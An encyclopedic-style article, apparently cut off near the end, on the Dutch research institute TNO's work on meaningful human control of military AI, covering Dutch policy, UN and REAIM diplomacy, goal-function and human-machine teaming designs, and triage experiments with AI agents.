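# TNO and meaningful human control of military AI

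## TNO and the debate on human control of weapons

TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, does research for governments and companies, including the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Part of its work for the ministry concerns artificial intelligence, particularly how armed forces can use AI systems while people still govern what the systems do. Meaningful human control (MHC) is the standard term in this debate for the requirement that people, informed and with enough time, govern what an AI system does and can answer for it. States have argued over the term for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition.

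### The organisation

A Dutch law established TNO in 1932 to support companies and governments. The institute is independent, has its head office in The Hague and employs about 3,900 people. Public money partly funds its early research and the programmes it shares with industry. Once a result is ready to be developed and applied, customers pay for all of the work under contract. TNO also licenses patents and software and founds companies to market its inventions.

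TNO's Defence, Safety and Security unit carries out its military research. The Ministry of Defence funds this work and uses the results, and it treats TNO as a regular knowledge partner, alongside the national aerospace and maritime research institutes. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government (2022) described multi-year research programmes and experiments that test autonomous weapon systems within legal and ethical limits, as well as research facilities that the ministry helps to fund at its strategic partners. TNO is legally independent, but this relationship still affects which questions it studies. A ministry that has already decided to buy autonomous systems needs research on how to use them responsibly more than research on whether to use them.

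### Where the term came from

The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013, and diplomats began using it in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. These talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A Group of Governmental Experts has conducted the talks since 2017, and every decision requires consensus.

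Other delegations preferred "sufficient" or "appropriate" human control, "human judgement" or "responsible governance". The choice of words follows policy to some extent, since a government that opposes new rules has reason to avoid a term that could become a legal test. According to the Dutch government in 2022, some states considered existing law adequate and wanted nothing further, while others wanted to clarify the law but would not commit to a ban. The Netherlands was long in this second group. A third group wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and a fourth wanted a new ban that would cover a large number of systems.

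Even governments that accept the principle of human control have trouble saying how much is enough. The political scientist Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, looked for the answer in what armed forces already do, and found that decades of practice have set a low standard. Her oldest case is air defence, which engineers have increasingly automated since the 1960s because human reactions were too slow for low-flying missiles. On the French Crotale, software detects and tracks targets, and the operator has a short time to override the sensor that the software has selected. Operators of such systems have little to do for long stretches and then a couple of seconds to authorise force, often without clearly understanding how the system reached its result. Bode concludes that having a person present throughout is little indication of the quality of the control.

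The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried in 2018 to say what that quality consists of. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility on which a person controls an action if it flows from a process that is responsive to reasons and that belongs to the person. For a system made of people and machines, this gives two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The behaviour of the whole system has to vary with the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and with the facts in the environment that bear on those reasons. If a civilian walks into the target area and the commander would regard that as a reason to stop, the system has to stop.
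- **Tracing.** It has to be possible to trace the system's actions back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what the system can do and who recognises their own moral responsibility for the effects.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the weapon directly. A Crotale operator who has two seconds to act and does not understand the software may fail the tracing condition, while a designer who worked on the system years earlier may satisfy it. The account appeals to engineers because they can design systems to meet the tracking condition. It leaves many questions open, including whose reasons count when the designer and the commander disagree, and how to measure either condition.

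Military writing more often describes control by the person's position relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person makes or approves decisions while the system operates. The Turkish manufacturer STM describes its Kargu-2 this way, saying that an operator performs its missions in full. The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area and then dives into a target. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it in March 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. STM rejected this, but Bode notes that it had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". If both modes exist, whether a person is in the loop depends on the mode selected on the day of use, which outsiders can hardly check.

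In a human-before-the-loop arrangement, people set the system's values and limits beforehand, and the system then acts without approval of each step. The Harpy, an older loitering munition, is a crude example. Its users decide before launch that it will attack radars, and it can then find and strike one without human intervention. Tracing may well hold here, since an officer who understands the weapon ordered the launch. Tracking is poor because the munition responds only to radar signals, and not to anything else the officer might care about, such as a hospital next to the radar. TNO's researchers envisage a much richer version, in which people also specify how a system should weigh one harm against another.

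### Dutch policy on autonomous weapons

The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) advises the Dutch government on foreign policy, and a separate committee, the CAVV, advises it on public international law. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), they advised that meaningful human control is always essential when armed forces deploy autonomous weapons. In a 2021 update with the same title, they went further and called on the government to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage specific targets without human involvement.

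The legal argument for the ban rests on international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage, and take precautions. In the councils' view, a machine cannot apply these rules independently, so a weapon without meaningful human control is already unlawful and a treaty would only make this explicit. But a state that expects software to become capable of such distinctions will not accept that existing law contains a prohibition, which is presumably why the councils wanted one in a separate protocol to the CCW.

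The councils recommended both regulation of and investment in semi-autonomous weapons, over which people keep meaningful control. They wanted the Netherlands to develop and buy such weapons with its allies, provided that human control is part of every stage from design and procurement to deployment. Whoever decides to use the weapon should have at least a minimum understanding of the information it processes and of the context, a requirement close to the tracing condition. The councils also suggested that states consider strict liability, under which a state would be liable for damage its weapon caused even if it had taken all due care.

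The cabinet replied on 17 June 2022. It fully accepted the recommendation of a ban and agreed to take human control as the starting point for regulating everything else. It only partly accepted the advice on weapon reviews, the legal checks that states must carry out on new weapons under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It said it would keep urging other states to carry out these reviews, but considered compulsory publication of the results unwise for reasons of state security and commercial confidentiality. It also reserved the right to study fully autonomous weapons that an adversary might use.

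The Dutch government was cautious about defining the ban, because a narrow definition would prohibit almost nothing and a wide one might cover two systems it considers important to national security: the Goalkeeper, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles, and the Patriot air defence system. It also declined to adopt a specific definition of meaningful human control, because the degree of control required depends on the situation. It gave the example of a missile approaching over the open sea, which calls for different limits than a chaotic fight in a densely populated area.

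The example is reasonable, but the Netherlands wants to prohibit weapons that lack meaningful human control and has not defined the term, so the limits of the prohibition remain a matter of case-by-case judgement. The systems it wants to exempt also belong to the class with the worst record in Bode's study. She drew on three cases in which air defence systems shot down airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and two cases of friendly fire by Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She counts the difficulty of human-machine interaction among the causes. The airliner shot down in 1988 was flying over the Persian Gulf, so using these systems at sea is not always straightforward either.

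In its reply, the cabinet wrote that human control can be exercised at different phases of a weapon's life, and that companies and knowledge institutes may share in it during development. The councils had also asked for attention to machine ethics and to the transfer of control between person and machine, which are both design problems that TNO works on.

They have since become more pressing. According to Dutch IT Channel's *Defensie zet onbemande systemen centraal*, a report on the defence white paper of June 2026, the ministry wants unmanned systems to deliver more than half of its operational effects within five years. It wants to use unmanned systems where possible and manned ones where necessary, and it gives priority to systems that the forces can field quickly over the most advanced ones. Unmanned systems need not be autonomous, since a pilot can steer a drone from a distance for its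 whole flight. But the minister and state secretary also wrote that war increasingly depends on who observes, decides and acts fastest, and a force that takes this seriously will be tempted to give people less time to decide.

### The REAIM summits

The Dutch government also tried to widen the international discussion beyond weapons. On 15 and 16 February 2023 it hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, with South Korea as co-organiser. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *About REAIM 2023*, the main aim was to move the subject higher on the political agenda, and the participants came from governments, industry, civil society, academia and think tanks. About 2,000 people attended, according to an estimate in Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023).

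The summit ended with a call to action. Just Security reported 57 endorsing states, while DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) reported 60. They included the United States and China but not Russia. According to Courthouse News, another twenty attending states had not signed by the end of the conference. The signatories pledged to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions in which armed forces use AI, and to provide safeguards and human oversight. In the text that the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published, they also invited companies, academia and civil society to contribute to further talks.

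The call to action was not binding, and Courthouse News noted that it fell short of existing restrictions on other weapons. Campaigners wanted a treaty with enforceable limits on autonomy in weapons. The Dutch parliament originally wanted a treaty too, and DutchNews traces the summit to a 2021 motion that asked the government to work on one regulating autonomous weapons. Compared with that motion, the call to action was a modest result. Its advantage was that it covered military AI in general, including the software that helps staff officers choose targets, while the UN talks deal only with weapons.

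TNO's documented part in the summit is a position paper. The organisers had invited academics and other stakeholders to submit papers, and TNO's *First global summit on AI in the military domain* (2023) announced a short opinion piece on how to put meaningful human control into practice. The position paper presented the Socio-Technological Feedback Loop, TNO's method for setting and revising the values of an AI system. The call to action was an agreement between governments, and there is no sign that the paper influenced its wording. The Dutch government also launched the Global Commission on responsible military AI at the summit, and the foreign ministry chose a different institute, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, as its secretariat.

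South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in September 2024, where about 60 states endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". China did not endorse it. The 2026 summit in A Coruña produced a declaration titled "Pathways to Action". The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsing states. The United States and China, which had both endorsed the first text, are not among them, and neither is Russia. Austria is on the list, although a 2023 article in Just Security had raised the question of whether states that want a complete ban on autonomous weapons, including Austria, would take part at all.

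### The UN talks at the end of 2026

In Geneva the Netherlands had a more direct influence. It chaired the Group of Governmental Experts and from 2024 led work on a "rolling text", a draft of the elements that an agreement on autonomous weapons could contain. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counted 46 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text at the end of 2025 and 76 by September 2026 (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Seventy of the 76 are parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The states endorsed slightly different versions because the draft kept changing.

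The group's mandate ran out in 2026, and the CCW's Review Conference in November had to decide what came next. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, described the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer's plan to negotiate for fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 and finish with a draft protocol. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

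The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to hold further discussions and develop new rules within two years, but the parties left open whether those rules would be binding. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that around 100 countries had backed legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them. The Swiss chair called the agreement a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country in favour of new law said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

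Some observers and former officers now want states to consider a process outside the CCW, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions used such processes. The Dutch government argued against this approach in 2022, saying that all the relevant military powers belong to the CCW and that a treaty without them might have little effect. In November 2026 those powers were still taking part in the CCW talks, and the consensus rule had allowed them to keep a commitment to binding rules out of the agreement.

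## Two ways to design human control

TNO's researchers have proposed two ways to keep military AI under human control. In the first, people write their values into a system beforehand as a mathematical function, and the system works out which action serves those values best. The second uses human-machine teams, in which people and AI systems divide a task and the people make every decision that affects human values. In *Meaningful Human Control*, the slides for a NATO seminar, Van Diggelen (2019) called the idea of programming human values into AI "techno-centric" and contrasted it with a "human-centric" perspective. So far, the support for both proposals comes mostly from argument.

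### The goal function

Elands, Huizing and colleagues set out the mathematical approach in the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator*. They begin with weaknesses in existing operations. Troops often have to interpret the rules of engagement, which govern when they may use force, under time pressure in the field. Commanders rarely quantify how an action contributes to the mission, so they may measure effort instead, such as the number of sorties or munitions dropped. Software already estimates collateral damage, and its designers chose which information it takes into account. With so many people and programs involved, hardly anyone can oversee the whole process or answer for the result. The researchers also dislike terms such as "human in the loop", because they suggest one person who is either inside or outside one unspecified loop.

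One remedy would be to program the rules of engagement into the machine. People can read such rules and can usually tell when a system has broken one. But the rules would have to cover every situation, and when two of them conflict, something has to weigh one against the other. The researchers therefore propose a goal function, which weighs ethical, legal and military goals and scores the possible outcomes of a system's actions. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

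U(x) = w₁g₁(x) + w₂g₂(x) + … + wₙgₙ(x)

Here x is an outcome, each g measures how well the outcome meets one goal, and each w is the weight of that goal. Elands and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that weighs travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety when it chooses a route. They want a military system to make the decision that qualified people would make if they had enough time and information.

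Different authorities would set different parts of the function:

- The legislator specifies the ethical and legal goals, including the laws of war, preferably in a form that applies to any military operation.
- The government and the military authorities add the strategic goals and rules of engagement for a particular mission.
- The commander turns these into a mission goal function, which must comply with everything set above it.
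- The manufacturer tests before deployment whether the system performs as the functions require.
- If something unlawful happens, judges decide who is accountable, using explanations from the commander, the manufacturer and the system.

The system must never change its own goal function. If no ethical goal function exists when a mission begins, the commander may define one under time pressure, and the legislator evaluates it.

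During a mission, the system estimates the state of the world, predicts the effects of each course of action and selects the one with the best score. It explains its choice to the commander, who can approve or veto it and can abort the mission later. The main attraction is that a legislature would make the hard trade-offs in advance, so officers would not have to make them under fire, and courts and campaign groups could inspect them. Elands and colleagues acknowledged that researchers still had to validate these benefits. They planned to start with choice experiments, in which researchers infer how much weight people give to each consideration from their choices between hypothetical options.

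### The Socio-Technological Feedback Loop

A goal function needs a procedure for choosing and revising its values. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), the position paper for the REAIM summit, proposed the Socio-Technological Feedback Loop (STFL), which has four nested loops. In the governance loop, legislators, lawyers and ethicists settle laws and principles. In the design loop, designers and developers use these to decide how people will control the system. In the configuration loop, developers build the system and users set its constraints. In the operation loop, users deploy it, allocate tasks and take over remotely where necessary. Each loop limits the ones inside it, and experience in operation can lead people to revisit decisions made in any of the others.

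The position paper describes the steps most fully for the configuration loop:

1. A formal body, probably the government, decides who sits on a stakeholder team. Members could include legal experts, legislators, ethicists, military users, engineers, AI developers and non-governmental organisations, all with a mandate to decide.
2. The team takes one system in one context and assesses the risks of unintentional harm.
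3. It defines the mission goals and the values that apply.
4. It decides whether to use a harm model, an approximate representation of those values and goals that can instruct the system, and which type.
5. It verifies and validates the approach, for example in simulation. The system has to interpret its surroundings correctly and keep unintentional harm below an acceptable level.
6. It judges whether people have meaningful control. If they do not, the team revises its choices. If they do, the system enters use and the team checks it periodically.

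A harm model may only need to be a set of rules if the system is predictable and the setting is narrow. The researchers give the Goalkeeper naval gun as an example. More complex settings need careful design of the interaction between people and AI. Elands and colleagues reserve the mathematical harm model for situations that are both complex and too fast for a person in the loop, such as a saturation attack, in which more missiles or drones arrive than people can deal with one by one. People then control the system before the loop, and the stakeholders have to weigh the risk of an incomplete set of values against the harm of not using AI.

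The researchers point out that no institution yet exists to judge whether a stakeholder team represents everyone it should. The paper also gives no procedure for handling disagreement within the team, although an ethicist, a naval officer and a campaigner may well disagree about what level of harm is acceptable. Whoever appoints the team therefore strongly influences the values it writes down.

### A counter-drone system with invented numbers

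The position paper illustrates the method with a United Nations compound in a country at war. Refugees from a nearby village are walking towards it when dozens of small drones carrying grenades approach. The commander has a counter-drone system, and she uses video from her own drone to avoid shooting down attackers above the refugees. Then the video fails. She can keep firing without knowing where the refugees are, cease fire, or switch the system to fully automatic. She chooses automatic fire. The system is less accurate than a skilled operator, but it still receives data from her drone and will not attack drones above people. Ceasing fire would have exposed the compound, and soon also the first refugees to reach it.

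The scenario contains no probabilities, so the numbers in this table are invented. They compare two of her options by the number of people harmed.

| Option | Possible outcomes | Expected harm | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire | Nobody harmed (probability 0.9) or five refugees harmed (probability 0.1) | 0.5 | 5 |
| Cease fire | One person harmed (certain) | 1 | 1 |

Expected harm is the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. For automatic fire this is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than the harm of 1 from ceasing fire, so a system that minimises expected harm keeps firing. Given the same values and information, a system that minimises the worst case compares 5 with 1 and ceases fire.

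The two rules also respond differently to new information. If p is the probability that automatic fire harms five refugees, the expected-harm rule favours firing as long as 5p is less than 1, or p is below 0.2. The worst-case rule ignores p and requires a ceasefire even if the risk is one in a million. The weights given to different harms can also change the expected-harm result. If the person harmed after a ceasefire is a soldier, and the legislator counts harm to a soldier as half of harm to a civilian, the expected harm of ceasing fire falls to 0.5. The two options then tie when p is 0.1.

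Elands, Huizing and colleagues mention both rules as available algorithms but do not say who should choose between them. They want people in authority to decide what a system should achieve and engineers to work out how it solves the problem. In this example, the aggregation rule determines whether refugees or people in the compound bear the risk. Choosing it is therefore a moral decision, even though it looks like an engineering one, and the legislator should set the rule along with the weights.

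At the end of the scenario, refugees report that insurgents are gathering rocket artillery in the village, and the commander has to decide whether to send her drone there, away from the air defence. Elands and colleagues write that a human operator must take over when the objective function and the system's model of the world do not cover a situation. But this commander switched to automatic fire because she could no longer see the refugees, so she would be taking back control when she is poorly placed to use it.

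### Moral decisions reserved for people

In setting out the human-centric approach, *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) broadly defines a moral decision as any decision that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy, including a decision to do nothing or to delegate. People make such decisions all along the chain of command, from the political choice to go to war down to the attack itself. Humans have meaningful control if they are able to make all the moral decisions and machines make none, though machines may carry out moral decisions that people made earlier.

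People need enough time and information to decide. If a car suddenly hands over to its driver in the middle of a traffic emergency, the driver has no real control and only becomes a scapegoat for the design. The researchers also doubt that general principles settle hard cases. They cite a US colonel's account of Taliban fighters shooting from the roof of an apartment building that may have families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, go in or withdraw, and the legal principles of distinction and proportionality do not determine which they should choose.

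People can exercise control before a moral problem arises or when it arises. Prior control gives them time to deliberate, but they have to guess at the circumstances. With real-time control they have fuller information, but perhaps only seconds to use it. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. Real-time control is not always available, since an enemy can jam the radio link, missiles can arrive too fast, and a swarm can contain more robots than people can steer.

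The researchers use team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of who on a team does which task and when. Their main example is a surveillance drone that flies low to inspect an area and unexpectedly meets civilians. Flying higher would protect the civilians' privacy but make the inspection less thorough. The table applies five of the patterns to this drone.

| Pattern | What the person does | What the drone does |
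|---|---|---|
| Take-over | Watches the mission, notices the civilians and chooses the height | Flies by itself until the person steps in |
| Prior control | Forbids low flight over civilians before the mission | Follows the rule during the mission |
| Prior control with a final decision | Sets limits beforehand and decides again when the moment comes | Follows the limits and waits for the decision |
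| Moral alert | Chooses the height after an alert | Recognises that the situation is morally sensitive and alerts the person |
| Artificial moral agent | Supplies the values from which the drone's moral model is built | Weighs inspection against privacy and chooses the height |

The patterns describe how work is divided but do not guarantee control. In the take-over pattern, the person must be available and understand the situation when the civilians appear. Van Diggelen and colleagues call acting as a failsafe dull and time-consuming, and a bored operator may miss the civilians. A moral alert would reduce this burden if the software can reliably recognise morally sensitive situations.

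### Weak points of both approaches

Under the goal-function approach, anyone who intervenes against the machine's plan is accountable for disregarding limits set by the legislator or the military authorities, and may have to justify the decision to judicial authorities. This is reasonable, since a commander could otherwise ignore those limits at will. But an officer who vetoes the plan has to explain why, while one who approves it can cite the goal function as a defence. A cautious officer may therefore let a doubtful attack proceed, even though the veto exists to stop such attacks. Delegates at the UN talks have begun to speak of "nominal human control". *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, explains this as including people mainly to satisfy policy, with little or no real agency. A veto that officers are afraid to use would come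 close to this. Requiring officers to justify approvals as well would remove the imbalance, but it would also take time.

The approach also depends on values that people can quantify. Counting casualties is fairly easy, but for the surveillance drone, someone would have to put a number on how much of a family's privacy to give up for a better chance of finding a bomb. A legislature might refuse to vote on such a number, or on the relative weight of soldiers and civilians. Elands, Huizing and colleagues suggest that hard-coded rules could set a "red line" around the goal function, which would avoid some of these trade-offs but make the solutions less useful. They also want states to publish their ethical goal functions so that outsiders can check them. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that some adversaries use human shields or hide weapons in hospitals, and such an adversary could learn from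 a published function how many civilians it takes to stop an attack.

The human-centric approach avoids the numbers, but it needs a line between making a moral decision and carrying one out. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that nobody can define this line clearly, and they leave it to experts to judge whether a machine has freedom in interpreting its orders. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. The answer is less clear for a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship, or an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The definition is least helpful for weapons like the unmanned vessel, which are the ones states argue about.

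It may also exclude too much. The researchers say it rules out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. They point out that software labelling radar contacts as friendly or hostile influences whom people shoot, yet they accept decision-support software as long as it works closely with a person. Whether that person makes the decision or merely confirms the label depends on the time and information available.

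### Where they meet and where they conflict

The two approaches overlap considerably in practice. Elands and colleagues expect that keeping a human in the loop will often be best, and suggest that moral models could also advise those humans. Van Diggelen and colleagues want people to make moral decisions in advance where possible. Both groups would accept the rule that the counter-drone system must not fire at drones above people, which is the simplest form of prior control. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications*, a page for the general public, describes AI systems as team partners and says that people bear final responsibility, but also recommends delegating as many tasks as possible "at an abstract level".

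The two approaches conflict when a machine must weigh values against each other during the mission. A system that compares five refugees at a probability of 0.1 with one certain casualty produces a result that no person chose for that situation. Under the human-centric definition, the system has made a moral decision even though people supplied every weight, whereas under the goal-function approach it has calculated what those people's values imply.

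Van Diggelen and colleagues do not rule out such machines, which they call artificial moral agents. They describe the technology as in its infancy and note that some people consider such agents incompatible with meaningful human control. But they write that if all the values in the model come from people, one might argue that people indirectly control the decisions. They add that this may be the only feasible form of prior control for highly capable machines in complex settings. Elands and colleagues make nearly the same argument for human-before-the-loop systems. Whether supplying the values amounts to making the decision probably depends on how well the people who set the weights could foresee the situation.

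### Restricting use or banning weapons

Van Diggelen and colleagues oppose a blanket ban on weapons that lack meaningful human control. They argue that inspecting a weapon can reveal a banned chemical but not whether humans have control, because control is a relation between people, technology and context. They add that a ban would give up the benefits of the technology. If a robot lacks meaningful human control in some conditions and a state therefore never uses it, soldiers may have to enter the line of fire in its place.

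The researchers would restrict autonomy to particular contexts. An army could allow armed ground robots on open battlefields but forbid them in cities, where civilians are more likely to be present. Navies already restrict the Goalkeeper in this way. It fires autonomously only in open waters and against fast incoming missiles, where targets are clearly identifiable and falling debris does less harm. The researchers call the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably its moral operational design domain. Some systems can do great harm and are too unpredictable to control, so no conditions qualify, and the researchers accept that this amounts to banning them.

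Supporters of a ban reply that the one the Dutch advisory councils proposed covers only fully autonomous weapons, so it need not keep a well-controlled robot from protecting soldiers. They argue that limits on context are also hard to verify, as the dispute over the Kargu-2 showed, and that a state at war can relax limits it set for itself. Another objection is one of principle, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises as the view that AI systems should never make life-or-death decisions. Restricting a weapon to an empty stretch of sea does not meet this objection if there are people aboard the target.

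TNO's researchers argue persuasively that the same weapon can be acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another. This is compatible with a treaty, which could also limit the contexts in which a weapon is used. The practical difference is that under a treaty states would decide together whether a system has no acceptable use, while national restrictions leave that decision to the armed forces that want the weapon.

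### The NATO research group

Researchers from both of TNO's approaches have taken these ideas into NATO. Van Diggelen and Marlijn Heijnen, a co-author of the STFL position paper, both belonged to HFM-330, a multinational NATO research group on meaningful human control.

HFM-330's final report, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025. NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The group concluded that meaningful human control is part of a complex system of people and technology and needs attention throughout an AI system's life. It found no universal solution, Nordic Defence Sector reported, but identified 17 possible methods, from design guidelines and measures of situational awareness to training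 for organisations. A "holistic bowtie model" relates the methods to individuals, systems, organisations and society.

Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, used a draft of the report. In its working description, people have control if they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI system, to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. This is looser than van Diggelen's definition because it does not reserve moral decisions for people. Both a system with a goal function and a human-machine team could satisfy it.

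The group also tried to turn the idea into requirements that engineers can test. It used six dimensions from earlier NATO work: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. One sample requirement is that a system must give trained people "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, decide and act. The square brackets mark a value that each project must set and then test with users in a live or simulated environment.

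## Experiments and workshops with human participants

Most of TNO's experiments on meaningful human control test the human-centric approach. Researchers give a person and an AI agent (software that can advise or act by itself) a simulated task with moral choices. They study how much control the person has, or feels, when the two divide the work in different ways. Two studies also used a very simple goal function.

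### Health professionals and a triage agent

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes a November 2020 experiment in which seven health professionals played a hospital doctor during a pandemic. They performed triage, deciding who gets which care when there is not enough for everyone. In each round they had to send 16 simulated patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. Patients got worse while they waited. The participants followed guidelines based on real Dutch ones, and their own values where the guidelines gave no answer.

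They first worked alone and then with three agents, always in this order:

- **Advising agent.** It recommended a treatment and showed survival chances, and the participant made every decision.
- **Task-sharing agent.** It handled routine patients and left morally sensitive cases to the participant, who could change the division.
- **Autonomous agent.** It triaged everyone according to values the participant had stated beforehand. The participant could watch but not intervene.

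The task-sharing and autonomous agents used a small goal function. Patients received one to three points for symptom severity. Participants had said whether age, profession, gender and family situation should affect priority, and each preference added or subtracted a quarter of a point. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, those with at least 1.5 went to the ward, and the others were sent home. A patient with average symptoms started at 2 points, so four favourable preferences would put them in intensive care and four unfavourable ones would send them home. If two patients tied for the last bed, the task-sharing agent left the choice to the participant. The autonomous agent followed a programmer's default and gave the bed to the first patient, although nobody had asked the participant about this moral question.

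The professionals rated the realism of the task at about 76 out of 100. In interviews, they said they felt most in control with the advising agent. Most seem to have preferred it, although the paper gives the number as three, five and all seven in different places. The task-sharing agent was faster, but several participants lost track of the overall situation because its decisions used up beds that their own patients might need. They valued being able to overrule it.

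All seven participants found the autonomous agent uncomfortable. Six ranked it last, and the seventh liked it only if a person could overrule it. Some agreed that it had followed their stated values, but none felt that stating those values had given them control. They also felt less responsible for its decisions.

Van der Waa and colleagues concluded that people feel more control when they quickly see the effects of that control. This is plausible, but participants working with the autonomous agent both saw those effects later and could not intervene, so the experiment cannot separate the influence of the two. Participants also always worked with this agent last, when they may have been tired. They were supposed to revise their values after watching it, but had only one round with it, so they never saw a correction take effect.

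The agents could explain their decisions, but participants under time pressure seldom read the explanations, though they later described them as useful. One said of the autonomous agent, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Participants may also have trusted the agents too much. When the advising agent disagreed with them, many changed their decision, and one reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice came from ten non-experts, who had judged the patients without any limit on beds.

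*Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (Van der Stigchel, 2021), a related thesis that TNO's Van Diggelen and Van den Bosch helped to supervise, tested this weakness. Participants performed triage with advice from either a biased or an unbiased agent, neither of which gave explanations. Those with the biased agent did not correct for its bias. So a machine's errors can pass unnoticed into human decisions even in the arrangement in which the health professionals felt most in control.

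### Three measures of control

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025), Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues tried to measure control more systematically. In February 2021 they gave a similar task to 21 people without medical training, aged 19 to 47. Each set of 16 patients had three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Participants again worked alone first, but then worked with the three agents in random order, which removed one weakness of the earlier study.

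The researchers divided meaningful human control into three components and scored each one separately.

| Component | What it should capture | How the researchers scored it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | Whether the person feels in control | Ratings of four statements about overview, time pressure and the quality of decisions, plus satisfaction with the decisions on four random patients | No significant difference between conditions |
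| Normative control | Whether the person can make the team follow outside rules | Share of decisions that a medical expert considered compliant with the guidelines | 54% overall, highest with the task-sharing agent, then the advising agent |
| Moral control | Whether the person can make the team follow their own values | +1, 0 or −1 for each decision, depending on its fit with the participant's stated values, then averaged | Close to zero in every condition |

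The paper's abstract reports that participants could exercise more control with the advising and task-sharing agents, but the differences in participants' ratings of their own control were not statistically significant (χ² = 6.17, 19 participants). A moderate difference could easily go undetected in a group this small. The questions were also imperfect. One asked whether the participant's decisions had led to a good distribution of care, and Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that someone with little control over the agent could still answer yes.

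Participants reported a lower moral load with the autonomous agent, meaning they felt less burdened by difficult choices. They also found working with it less believable than working with the advising agent (effect size 0.41) or the task-sharing agent (0.32). Both differences are moderate, and these are the only effect sizes in the paper.

The results for normative control are clearer. Compliance with the guidelines was significantly higher with the advising and task-sharing agents than with the autonomous one, and more of the simulated patients survived. The researchers concluded that people with direct control over the team make better decisions than agents that rely on prior instructions. But participants had the most direct control when they worked alone, and compliance was lowest then, though not significantly lower than with the autonomous agent. The benefit seems to come from combining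 a person with an agent, though some of it may also come from practice, since everyone worked alone first.

Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a weak measure of control, because a team can follow the guidelines by chance without anyone controlling it. Their scoring also has a problem, because the expert, an ambulance nurse with over twenty years of experience, judged each patient separately and did not know how many beds were free. A participant who sent a very ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward, to save the last intensive care bed for someone sicker, would lose a point.

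The measure of moral control failed. If a participant had said that married people should have priority, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, to the ward 0 and home −1. Sending a married patient with mild symptoms home therefore lowered the participant's score, even if it was medically right.

The average was also slightly negative for the autonomous agent, although the participant's values were part of its program. In the paper's example, a participant favours patients who are older, female, married or working in care. A single male librarian of 28 scores 1.2 and goes home, while a married female nurse of 62 with the same symptoms and fitness scores 2.6 and goes to the ward. The stated values could therefore change the treatment, but the measure did not detect them.

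The researchers mainly blame their questionnaire, which asked people directly about their values instead of observing their choices. If people do not act on the preferences they state in a questionnaire, a system whose goal function faithfully reflects those preferences may still do things they would reject.

### Soldiers and a robot dog

TNO's study with soldiers was an early design exercise for the Ministry of Defence. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagined a four-legged robot, similar to Boston Dynamics' Spot, with the abilities they expected such machines to have in about eight years. It carried cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers. They left it unarmed because the ministry did not envisage arming such robots.

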